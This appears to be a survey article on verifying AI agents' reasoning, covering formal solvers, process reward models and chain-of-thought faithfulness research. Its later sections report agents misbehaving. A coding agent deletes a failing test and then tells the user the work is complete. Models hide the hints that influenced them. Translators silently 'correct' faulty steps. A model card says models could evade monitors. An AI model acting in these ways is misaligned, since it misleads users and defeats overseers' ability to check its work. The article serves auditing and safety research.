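| Score used | GPT-4o mini: correct answers | GPT-4o mini: steps not verified | Llama 3.1 8B: correct answers | Llama 3.1 8B: steps not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 32.6% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
| Fidelity only | 71.0% | 37.2% | 64.0% | 48.8% |
| Solver only | 73.2% | 15.8% | 62.5% | 7.9% |
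| Both | 73.2% | 10.8% | 63.6% | 9.9% |

The solver produced nearly all of the gain in verified steps, but Llama's answers improved just as much with only the fidelity check and no solver. The comparison doesn't include retries triggered at random, which would show how much of the improvement came just from a second attempt.

The researchers also used about 6,000 of the corrected chains to train three of the models to spot and retract their own bad steps. Llama's accuracy rose substantially, to 68.1%, without any solver running. But across the eight sets, about 43% of its steps failed the solver's verification, slightly more than before training.

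### VeryTrace

Many steps contain arithmetic or hard limits that ordinary code can check. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses code to check those parts and an LLM to check the rest. First, a model lists the problem's facts, assumptions and constraints without seeing the reasoning. A second model call translates the reasoning into a small formal language with four kinds of step: compute, assume, deduce and conclude. Code then repeats the calculations, tests constraints such as "position ≠ [2, 3]" after every step, and checks that no step relies on a later one. An LLM judges each deduction separately from its stated premises. If any check fails, the original model receives the step number and the fault and tries again, for up to five rounds in all.

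Listing the constraints before seeing the reasoning could help catch misread requests. A model that reads only "our next free afternoon" might write down that both people must be free, which would conflict with step 1. It might instead make the same mistake as the agent, or miss the ambiguity. The translator is told to add any further assumptions it finds in the reasoning, so it would add the agent's misreading to the list, and an LLM would have to notice the conflict. An LLM would also have to judge step 3, because it involves no arithmetic.

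The researchers tested VeryTrace on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, on 300 tasks that involve steering a robot through a grid, and on puzzles about family relationships. Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking solved 25 of the competition problems by itself and 27 with VeryTrace. On the grid tasks, VeryTrace raised its success rate from 60.3% to 89.3%, while the better of two methods that only prompt the model to check itself reached 70.0%. On the family puzzles, VeryTrace reached 70.0%, but one of those prompting methods reached 70.3%.

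Weaker models gained too, but those gains are harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 70B went from solving one competition problem to solving eight. The checker ran on the Qwen model, which could solve 25 of the problems without help, so Llama may have benefited from the stronger model's hints.

How much the code contributes depends on the subject. Code handled 81% of the checks on compute steps in the competition problems and 62% to 71% in the grid tasks, but only 3% in the family puzzles. Replacing all the code checks with LLM judgements reduced the number of competition problems solved from 27 back to 25. It also lowered success on the largest grids from 82% to 77%, but raised it on the smallest from 98% to 99%. Having a model list the constraints separately added one solved competition problem and about six points on small grids, but slightly lowered the score on the family puzzles.

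VeryTrace combines exact code with an LLM's judgement. When used only to check solutions to school mathematics problems, it accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones, so it still misjudged about one solution in ten.

### When the translation is wrong

The solver's guarantee covers only the formulas it receives. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) calls translation into formulas an independent point of failure, because two different translations can lead to the same verdict, which doesn't show which one was faithful. Small slips can change the result. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives an example in which a model translates one verb as "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, and a solver treats the two as unrelated. A model can also drop the words "for all" or invent a premise. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) also describes translations whose premises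 contradict each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a solver that checked only whether the conclusion follows would accept every step built on such premises.

Mistakes of this kind can cause both false alarms and missed errors. The most worrying for an auditor are translations that repair the error the auditor is looking for, which Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call "silent correction" in *FaithformBench*. They took mathematical steps that people had marked as valid, altered them to make them false, and had eight systems translate both versions into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If an altered step really is false but Lean can prove its translation, the translator must have changed the step's meaning.

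In one case, the altered step contained the equation 3ˣ = 5. The translation model, Kimina, declared x to be a natural number instead of a real number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the premise was false and the conclusion followed trivially. Kimina had given x the right type when it translated the original, correct step. All four translators trained for this work often made silent corrections, and the ones that were best at handling correct steps made the most corrections. General-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made them much less often.

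A translator could do the same to step 3 of the calendar run. It might translate the search result as "no events on Friday", dropping the word "client", because a sensible person would search for every kind of event before calling an afternoon free. The solver would then certify a valid inference that the agent never made.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports how often translation failed in a system that checks students' proofs. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). The most common cause was that the translator corrected a small slip by the student, such as a missing matrix transpose, despite instructions to preserve mistakes. If the rate for correct steps applied to agents and translation errors were independent, a correct trace of 28 steps, the average length of Rahman and colleagues' software traces, would have a 39% chance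 of containing at least one unfaithful translation.

Neither LogicTrack nor VeryTrace reliably detects these mistakes. LogicTrack retries malformed translations, but a well-formed mistranslation goes straight to the solver. Zhong and colleagues had an LLM rate the faithfulness of 400 VeryTrace translations from 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 when the final verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong. They see this as a sign that better translation leads to better verdicts, but the difference is too small to support much of a conclusion.

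### From puzzles to agents

None of these results come from agents that call tools. LogicTrack's eight benchmarks cover logic puzzles, science questions, tax law and short passages of text, all with premises written out in advance. VeryTrace's grid tasks are the closest to an agent's work, but the model writes the whole route before the robot moves, so it never has to interpret an unexpected observation. *AgentRx*'s code checks run on real tool output, but they compare values and don't prove that a thought follows from what the agent has seen.

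Tool output makes translation harder. An agent can infer from "No results" that there is no client event only if the search worked and covered the right calendar, and someone has to decide whether to add those conditions as premises. Strict validity may also be the wrong standard for much of what agents do. A programmer who sees a test fail right after an edit reasonably suspects the edit, although the failure could have other causes. A solver would find a countermodel to that inference, as it does for step 3, and couldn't distinguish the sensible guess from the careless one.

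### Hiding the evidence

A verifier that gives probabilities can deal with guesses of this kind. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, ask how strongly the text that a step cites supports its claim. The model writes its reasoning as separate claims, each with the passages it relies on and, optionally, a confidence o. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability that the claim is supported, first with the full text (p₁) and then with the cited passages blanked out (p₀). The method measures the distance between two probabilities in bits:

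D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Justifying the stated confidence requires D(o‖p₀) bits from the evidence. The step fails if the evidence supplies fewer than that, where the amount supplied is D(p₁‖p₀).

Suppose the calendar agent is 90% confident at step 3 that Friday afternoon is free. With the search result hidden, the verifier gives the claim a probability of 5%, and with the result visible, 60%. The claim needs D(0.9‖0.05) = 3.43 bits and gets D(0.6‖0.05) = 1.65, so the step fails. (The paper uses the same 90% and 5% in an example but miscalculates the distance as 3.2 bits.)

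In the usual case, where both o and p₁ are higher than p₀, the step passes exactly when p₁ is at least o. Step 3 fails because 60% is less than 90%, and it would still fail if hiding the search result lowered the probability to 30% instead of 5%. Hiding the text changes the verdict only when the verifier assigns the claim a high probability without it. If the verifier assigns 95% without the cited text and 97% with it, a step with a stated confidence of 90% fails because the text raises the probability by only two points.

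In the experiments, the researchers required a fixed confidence of 75% instead of using the model's own confidence. In one task, Mistral 7B had to recall a value after 2,048 tokens of filler. The answers were right in 99.5% of the traces that passed and 63.7% of those that failed. With half as much filler, 45% of the traces failed the test even though 97% of their answers were right. On QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test closer to ordinary work, only 21% of Llama 3.1 8B's traces passed. Of those, 83% had the right answer, compared with 62% of the rest. Traces that passed were clearly more likely to have right answers, but an auditor who investigated every failure would spend most of the time on correct answers.

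This test could at least flag step 1 as doubtful. Given the words "our next free afternoon", a verifier might assign the agent's reading a probability of 40%, whereas a solver would accept that reading as a premise. But the 40% would be the verifier's own guess about what the user meant.

### Process reward models

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, not only the final answer. The idea comes from mathematics, where a wrong line in a proof is usually easy to identify. According to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the first collection of human labels for such steps was PRM800K, from 2023, with about 800,000 steps from 75,000 solutions. The trained model reads a problem and a partial solution and estimates whether the latest step is good. A developer can use the scores to choose among several solutions or to reward good steps during further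 training.

Because human labels are expensive, researchers also generate labels automatically. They take a partial solution, have a model finish it K times, and label the latest step with the share of attempts that reach the right answer:

label = successful completions / K.

A step can be scored by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it succeeds, so six successes in eight attempts give the step 0.75. This works in mathematics because a model can return to the same line as often as necessary. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file to try again. *TRCA* (2026) notes that the alternatives for agents usually require a lot of human labelling or many extra model calls. Researchers have still started to build reward models for agents. The survey *The Horizon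 Gap* (2026) describes one of them, AgentPRM, which scores an agent's steps for promise and progress.

Reward models trained on mathematics don't transfer to tool use. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has 984 test cases, each with the history of a run and two possible next actions, one right and one plausible but wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

| Verifier | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
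|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reward models trained on mathematics | 30–59% | 34–69% | 37–53% | 58–67% | 51–53% |
| Best reward model trained on tool use | 84.7% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 91.5% | 93.0% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 87.3% | 82.5% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |

The tool-trained model has the best average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL, one of the two sources of its training examples. Without BFCL, it averages 76%, while Claude and GPT-5 both average about 85%. The tool-trained model is much cheaper to run than either, because it has only 4 billion parameters.

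Claude and GPT-5 did worse than guessing on BFCL, which is odd because the researchers had used both models to verify the benchmark's labels. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the right choice may depend on rules that are easy to overlook. In one BFCL case, a user wants some files copied, and the agent gives the copy command their full paths. The command works only inside the current folder, so the agent should have changed folder first. This is a logic error in the sense of classical planning, because the agent understood the request but missed a prerequisite.

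Choosing between two actions is easier than finding errors in a complete trace. Fan and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct (+1), neutral (0) or wrong (−1). The neutral label covers reasonable exploration, such as opening a valid web page that turns out to be down. Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects it. In the calendar run, steps 3, 4 and 5 would get −1, and the label for step 1 would depend on how the annotator read "our". Two annotators labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

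The researchers then tested 20 LLMs as verifiers by prompting them, without any special training. Gemini 3 Flash did best, labelling 81.6% of steps correctly. Judging by the label counts, calling every step correct would have scored roughly 63%. Gemini correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in 65.8% of runs. Like the best open-weight model, it tended to call too many steps correct and had the most trouble with neutral steps. Often nothing in a neutral search shows whether it will turn out to be useful ten steps later.

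Step scores can still help choose between runs. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was given eight runs for each of GAIA's research questions and picked one. Its pick was correct 56.6% of the time when it judged only whether each run had succeeded, and 64.2% when it also used its step scores. At least one of the eight runs was correct for 77.4% of the questions.

Training on the labels seems to help a good deal. Training one model on 800 of the runs raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. But the collection contains five runs of every task, so unless the researchers kept all five on the same side of the split, some of the improvement may come from training on the same tasks used in the test.

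### Progress advantage

Oh and colleagues show how to score steps without training a separate verifier. Developers usually improve a language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version, the reference. If this training reaches its optimum, the new model π* is related to the reference π_ref by

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp(A(s, a)/β),

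where s is everything in the trace so far, a is the next token, and β is the strength of the penalty. A is the advantage, which measures how much better a is than the model's average choice at that point. Taking logarithms gives a formula that anyone with both versions of the model can calculate:

A(s, a) = β log (π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)).

Suppose β is 1. If training raised a token's probability from 10% to 30%, its advantage is ln 3, or about 1.1. If training lowered it from 20% to 5%, its advantage is about −1.4. An auditor combines the advantages of all the tokens in a step, for example by averaging them. Earlier work used the same ratio as a reward in mathematics, where nothing unpredictable happens between one line and the next. Oh and colleagues prove that when tool results are unpredictable, the ratio no longer equals the reward but still equals the advantage.

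They first used these scores, which they call "progress advantage", to choose the best of eight runs. Averaged over four agent benchmarks, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate was 54.7% for a run chosen at random and 62.1% for the run with the best score. Choosing with the reward models they compared gave 52% to 55%. Compared with a single run in which the agent always took its most likely next token, the scores improved results only on the benchmarks set in an online shop and an airline's customer service. On the other two, results were the same or slightly worse.

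The scores also predicted whether a run would succeed, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one (0.5 is guessing). On airline tasks, progress advantage had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 across four models, and beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge for three of them. On retail tasks, Claude was well ahead for three of the four models (0.85 against 0.69, 0.90 against 0.68, and 0.86 against 0.72) and level on the fourth, at 0.66.

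These results may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each task. They report, however, that one fixed way also beat the alternatives. The theory also assumes that training reached its optimum, which outsiders can't verify. An auditor needs token probabilities from both versions of the model, so the method works for open-weight models but not for Claude or GPT. The score reflects what training rewarded, which isn't always good reasoning. If training rewarded agents that pick an interpretation and carry on, the misreading at step 1 could get a high score.

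*AttnSR* (2026) also scores steps without a separate verifier, but uses the scores for training. It traces the model's attention back from the final response to find the earlier steps that mattered most, then rewards or penalises those steps according to the outcome. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this improved results and reduced the number of actions by 29.9%.

### What each method can certify

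| Method | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver (LogicTrack) | The translated conclusion follows from the translated premises | Misread requests, false premises, mistranslations | LLM calls to translate and judge each step, plus rewrites |
| Code with LLM judgements (VeryTrace) | The translated calculations and coded constraints are correct, and an LLM accepts the rest | Missing constraints, bad deductions that the LLM accepts | LLM calls that grow with the number of steps, for up to five rounds |
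| Evidence test | A verifier finds the claim well supported by the cited text | Mistakes that the verifier shares, relevant text that the step didn't cite | At least two readings per step, with access to probabilities |
| Process reward model | The step resembles steps with good labels | Errors in unfamiliar kinds of task | Many labelled steps for training, then cheap scoring |
| Progress advantage | Training made the step more likely | Bad habits that training rewarded | Token probabilities from two versions of the model |

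Only the solver and the code checks can prove anything, and their proofs are most useful where translation is easy, such as for sums, dates, stock levels and access rights. For the rest of a trace, a prompted LLM competes strongly with the specialised verifiers. It matched or beat the tool-trained reward model on three of the four parts of ToolPRMBench, and it beat progress advantage on most of the retail tests.

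A solver can also find a misreading once someone supplies the missing premise. If the user confirms that "our" meant both people, the auditor can add the premise that an afternoon is suitable only if the user and Ana are both free, then test the agent's assumption that the user's calendar is enough. The solver finds a countermodel in which the user is free and Ana is on a train.

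## Does the written reasoning show why the agent acted?

A solver takes its premises from what the agent wrote, so its result applies to the agent's decision only if the agent acted on those premises. The agent may not have done so, because a language model computes much more than it writes down, and its text may leave out some of what determined its next action.

A sound-looking trace can accompany a bad decision. Suppose an agent picks a hotel because it came first in the search results, then writes a paragraph about the hotel's location and price. The hotel may be a poor choice even if every sentence is true. An agent can also give a correct answer with a flawed trace. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that correctly answered "Animorphs" because it associated a phrase in the question with a related book, a connection it never checked.

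Written reasoning can mislead an auditor by leaving out what drove the agent's choice. The agent may also act against its own reasoning, or give a final report that contradicts both its reasoning and its actions. These contradictions are visible in the trace, but omissions are not, so researchers who study omissions plant a known influence on the agent's choice themselves.

### Planting a hint

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual test. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the researchers assume that the hint caused the switch and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it:

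faithfulness rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, the model admitted a hint's influence on 25% of the questions where it had switched its answer after seeing the hint. DeepSeek-R1 did so on 39%. Both models are now old, but people still often cite these figures when arguing about whether written reasoning can be trusted.

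Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched its answer after seeing a hint. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 also scored higher than it had in Anthropic's test, at 74.8%, so the higher figures don't show that models have become more honest. Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments.

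The result depends on the judge, even when the transcripts are identical. The 69.7% came from Claude Sonnet 4, while a combination of keyword rules and three other models gave 82.6% for the same switches. Young argues in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that one number can capture.

Models also leave some influences out of their written reasoning much more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the hints stating that the model had chosen the same answer before. The second kind is closer to what an agent encounters, since an agent rereads its own earlier conclusions at every step.

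Researchers disagree about what an omitted hint proves. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that written reasoning needs further verification before it is treated as an explanation, though they still consider it useful for monitoring. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) say the hint test confuses false reasoning with incomplete reasoning, because any short text leaves out much of what a model computes. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the reasoning classed as unfaithful by the hint test was classed as faithful by other tests. Allowing longer reasoning also made models mention the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

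That objection is fair as a description of the model, but it doesn't help an auditor much. If the trace omits the cause of a decision, the auditor will look in the wrong place even if the rest is accurate.

### When the hint comes from a tool

Agents get much of their information from tools, but most hint tests put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*. In one of their scenarios, about a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, they gave the model evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. They put the same text either in the user's message or in a tool result.

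The researchers recorded how often the answer followed the user's preference (F) and how often the reasoning behind those answers recorded a decision to follow it (V). The rate of silent adoption is then

F × (1 − V).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, silent adoption is 20%.

All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, with differences ranging from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Silent adoption was 3 to 21 points higher for tool results. Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about information in the user's message.

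Coincidence may explain part of the gap. Each question has two sides, so a model that ignores the evidence can still agree with the user, and its reasoning then has no influence to disclose. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the same model took no firm position without the evidence. But if models ignore tool results more often than user messages, coincidental matches would still inflate the rate of silent adoption for tools. The researchers also wrote the tool call themselves, so the test doesn't cover how an agent chooses its tools.

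They then asked GPT-5.6 Luna to detect answers that had followed the preference. It ranked such an answer above one that hadn't in 71% to 73% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer added one to two percentage points when the evidence was in the user's message, and made no detectable difference when the evidence came from a tool. Written reasoning may therefore help auditors least with influences that come through tools, which are the most specific to agents.

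### When the model has to write its working

Most planted hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes tasks that a model can't complete without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it tends to do so but doesn't have to. In the first kind of task, the written reasoning is part of the computation, so it should be more informative.

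METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) tested this with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve and clues of varying difficulty. A simple clue stated the answer, while a harder one might hide it in a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to work out the clue. In only three did the reasoning plausibly omit both the clue and the steps the model took to decode it.

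METR's relaxed definition of faithfulness is easier to meet than the standard in the hint test. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The model invented the dream but showed all the working, so its reasoning is faithful under this definition. That would be good enough for an auditor looking for a wrong calculation, but the reasoning would still mislead one who wants to know where the agent got its numbers.

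METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without showing it the clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of those that hadn't. Even when the reasoning didn't state that the model had used a clue, it usually contained other evidence, such as an answer that appeared without a derivation.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 newer models. With simple hints, models silently followed the hint 3 to 38 points more often than they chose that option by chance. With hints that required arithmetic, the excess was at most about five points. GPT-5.5 had the highest figure for simple hints, but OpenAI shows outsiders only summaries of its models' reasoning, and those summaries may leave out some mentions of the hint. The result for harder hints is also ambiguous, because a model may ignore a hint that it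 can't decode.

Which tasks are hard depends on the model. Most of the models needed written reasoning for hints that involved multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. These hints required only the remainder after dividing the product by four, which depends on the last two digits of each number, so they were easier than multiplying the full numbers. As models improve, they will need to write down their working for fewer steps.

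Two studies show that written reasoning explains some of agents' decisions better than others. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used a probe of a model's activations to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would fail a task without a tool. The probe's AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. A model may therefore have most of the relevant information before it writes a justification for a tool call, although the models didn't always act on that information. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents had to keep track of locks that changed during the task. Fresh reasoning at each step sharply reduced violations, and the agents' actions followed what they had written. When agents didn't reason, the state that researchers could read from their activations didn't explain their actions.

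A model can probably misread intent without showing it in its written reasoning. The calendar agent needs no intermediate steps to take "our" as "my user's", so it could easily have opened one calendar without writing down its interpretation. An agent is more likely to write out steps that an auditor can check when it adds up travel times or compares ten free slots. This would make planning errors easier to find in written reasoning than misreadings, but nobody seems to have tested that directly.

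Misbehaviour may also be harder to detect in the reasoning of newer models. According to the model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, GPT-6 Astra shows a "substantial decrease" in how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that instructed them to. OpenAI found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions, but concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

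### When the action contradicts the reasoning

An agent may reason that it should search for a flight but open the user's email instead. *Diagnosing with Insights* calls this an "action mismatch", and it is the same kind of error as MAST's "acting against the stated reasoning".

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured how often agents' actions contradicted their written decisions in simulated poker games, where agents choose to fold, check, call or raise. When the agents had to state their decision on a separate line, the contradiction rate was only 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program instead tried to extract the decision from ordinary sentences, the apparent rate was 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. The program often extracted the wrong action from sentences like "I could call here,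 but raising is stronger".

These rates are lower than in the IT-outage study, where agents acted against their reasoning in 31% to 94% of runs. This is partly because Wang counted decisions rather than runs. If each decision has an independent 1.4% chance of a mismatch, a run with 50 decisions has about a 51% chance of containing at least one. The outage agents also wrote freely about what to do next, so the judge may sometimes have mistaken an option the agent was considering for its decision.

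Wang found more inconsistency between the reasoning and the stated decision. The agents estimated their chance of winning, calculated the minimum chance that would justify calling, and restated a rule for choosing an action. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning and calculated a minimum of 16.7%. Its rule required a raise whenever the estimate exceeded the minimum by more than five percentage points, but it decided to call because its cards had only "marginal strength". It then called, so a check that compared only the stated decision with the action would have found no error.

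Such misapplied rules made up a third of the errors that Wang could interpret in Haiku's play, and 99.5% of them erred on the side of caution. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so an inability to compare two numbers doesn't fully explain the caution. The calls weren't necessarily all bad poker, either. The rule ignores much of what a good player considers, and Haiku may have had a sensible reason to call that didn't fit the rule it had written down.

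Wang's results suggest that developers can take an easy precaution by having the agent state each important decision in a fixed format. Code can then compare each decision with the action that follows, and a judge can concentrate on whether the decision follows from the reasoning.

### When the final report contradicts both

In one real coding session, an agent had to update a set of software tests. It couldn't get one of them to pass, so it deleted the test and acknowledged this in its reasoning. In its summary to the user, it then marked the tests as converted with a green tick. The reasoning and the log were accurate, but a user who read only the summary would have thought the work was complete.

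The session comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, August 2026), in which the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions. An LLM judge looked for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished work complete, overstating certainty and concealing errors. It marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

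The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from the public SWE-chat collection, which the study rounds to "around 2%". In 3,627 of Transluce's own sessions, the rate was 0.1%. The rate across both sets is about 1%, so the 2% figure applies only to SWE-chat. The models, tasks and users may all have differed between the sets, and the figures don't show which of these mattered.

The real frequency of misleading reports is probably higher than these rates, because the researchers designed the judge to avoid false alarms in severe cases and didn't count milder overselling. Tang and colleagues also recorded inaccurate self-reports in their 20,574 sessions, but only where the developer had noticed and objected, whereas Transluce's judge could find a false report that the user had believed.

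If an agent deletes a test and its summary says otherwise, an auditor can detect the contradiction more reliably than a hidden motive, because the log records the deletion. The reasoning adds evidence that the agent had registered the deletion before it wrote the summary. Without it, the auditor could still prove that the summary was false but would find it harder to tell whether it was misleading or careless.

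### Checking beliefs before the agent acts

In a paper published in April 2026, Yuan and colleagues propose checking an agent's reasoning before the agent acts on it. Their system, SAVER, has the model write four candidate chains of reasoning, each in a different style, such as starting from assumptions or starting from evidence. SAVER selects two that differ in structure, so that they are less likely to share a mistake. It then checks each step for six types of fault, including missing assumptions, unjustified inferences and circular reasoning, and records where each fault occurs and what would count as fixing it. The model rewrites only the faulty steps, and SAVER checks the result again, for up to ten rounds.

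In one case, the model had to find an arena's seating capacity. One candidate estimated it at 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged this as an unjustified inference, and the repaired version used the exact figure from a source.

The paper calls its goal "faithful reasoning", but it uses the term in a different sense from the hint test. Each step s receives a support score Γ(s) between 0 and 1, based on the task, the earlier steps and the available evidence. The share of unfaithful steps in a chain of L steps is

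U = (number of steps with Γ(s) < 0.5) / L.

So a step is "unfaithful" if the evidence doesn't support it. The guess of 3,700 had too little support, but the model may have accurately reported that it was guessing. In the hotel example, the evidence could fully support every sentence about location and price even though none of them explains the choice. SAVER can catch the guess, but it can't find the hidden reason for choosing the hotel.

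Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER on six sets of questions with three small models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several sources:

| Method | Correct answers | Chains with no fault found | Steps judged unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Debate between several agents | 43.1% | 36.7% | 23.9% |
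| SAVER without the audit | 43.8% | 42.7% | 26.7% |
| SAVER without the repairs | 44.0% | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| SAVER | 43.7% | 81.4% | 9.1% |

SAVER's chains contain far fewer faults, but the same audit protocol guides the repairs and scores the chains, so the model is partly learning to satisfy its checker, as with LogicTrack. The answers are an independent test, and they were no better with the audit and repairs than without them. SAVER's improvement over ordinary reasoning seems to come from writing several candidates and choosing among them.

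Better-supported reasoning could still matter more in agent tasks than in answering these questions, since an agent may store an unsupported belief and act on it many steps later. The experiments don't test this, because the models took no consequential actions.

### When the reasoning is hidden

All of these checks are harder when a provider withholds the full reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), the summaries that Claude models return are about a fifth as long as the reasoning, and one covered only the formatting of the answer and none of the mathematics. If a summary doesn't mention Ana's calendar, an auditor can't tell whether the agent never thought of it or the summariser left it out. A summary may also hide a contradiction between two steps. Developers can see how many reasoning tokens OpenAI's models used, as *Beyond Training* (2026)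 notes, but the count doesn't show what the tokens contained.

The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning trace. In Young's tests, a keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Keyword searches are crude, but the difference is large enough to show that an auditor who reads only the answers would miss many acknowledgments.

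Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers changed models' answers by inserting text into their reasoning, then asked the models about it. Most of the models rarely disclosed the influence. Qwen3-235B disclosed it about 71% of the time when the inserted text was plausible, but 17.9% when it was extreme.

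An auditor can still draw many conclusions from an agent's actions and tool results. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which tool the agent chose, where each argument came from, what the tool returned, and which later steps used the result. With this record, an auditor can trace a wrong figure in a report back to the search that produced it.

An auditor can also check whether the agent had enough evidence before it acted. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) does this with a program that replays each run. For every action, the program checks that the agent made the necessary enquiries first, used the right tool and arguments, and produced the intended change. It accepts different routes to the same result and doesn't use the written reasoning or an LLM judge. The study found that agents may retrieve relevant information but still act without the decisive piece.

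The move to Friday in the calendar run would fail such a check. The log shows that the agent had searched only for client events and had opened only one calendar, so whatever hidden reasoning it did, it had no evidence that either person was free.

An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the agent misread "our" or forgot to check Ana's calendar. An auditor who can rerun the agent could test this by replacing "our next free afternoon" with "the next afternoon when Ana and I are both free" and running both versions several times. If the agent usually opens both calendars with the new wording but not with the old one, it probably misread the original phrase. If it still opens only one, the problem is more likely in its planning.
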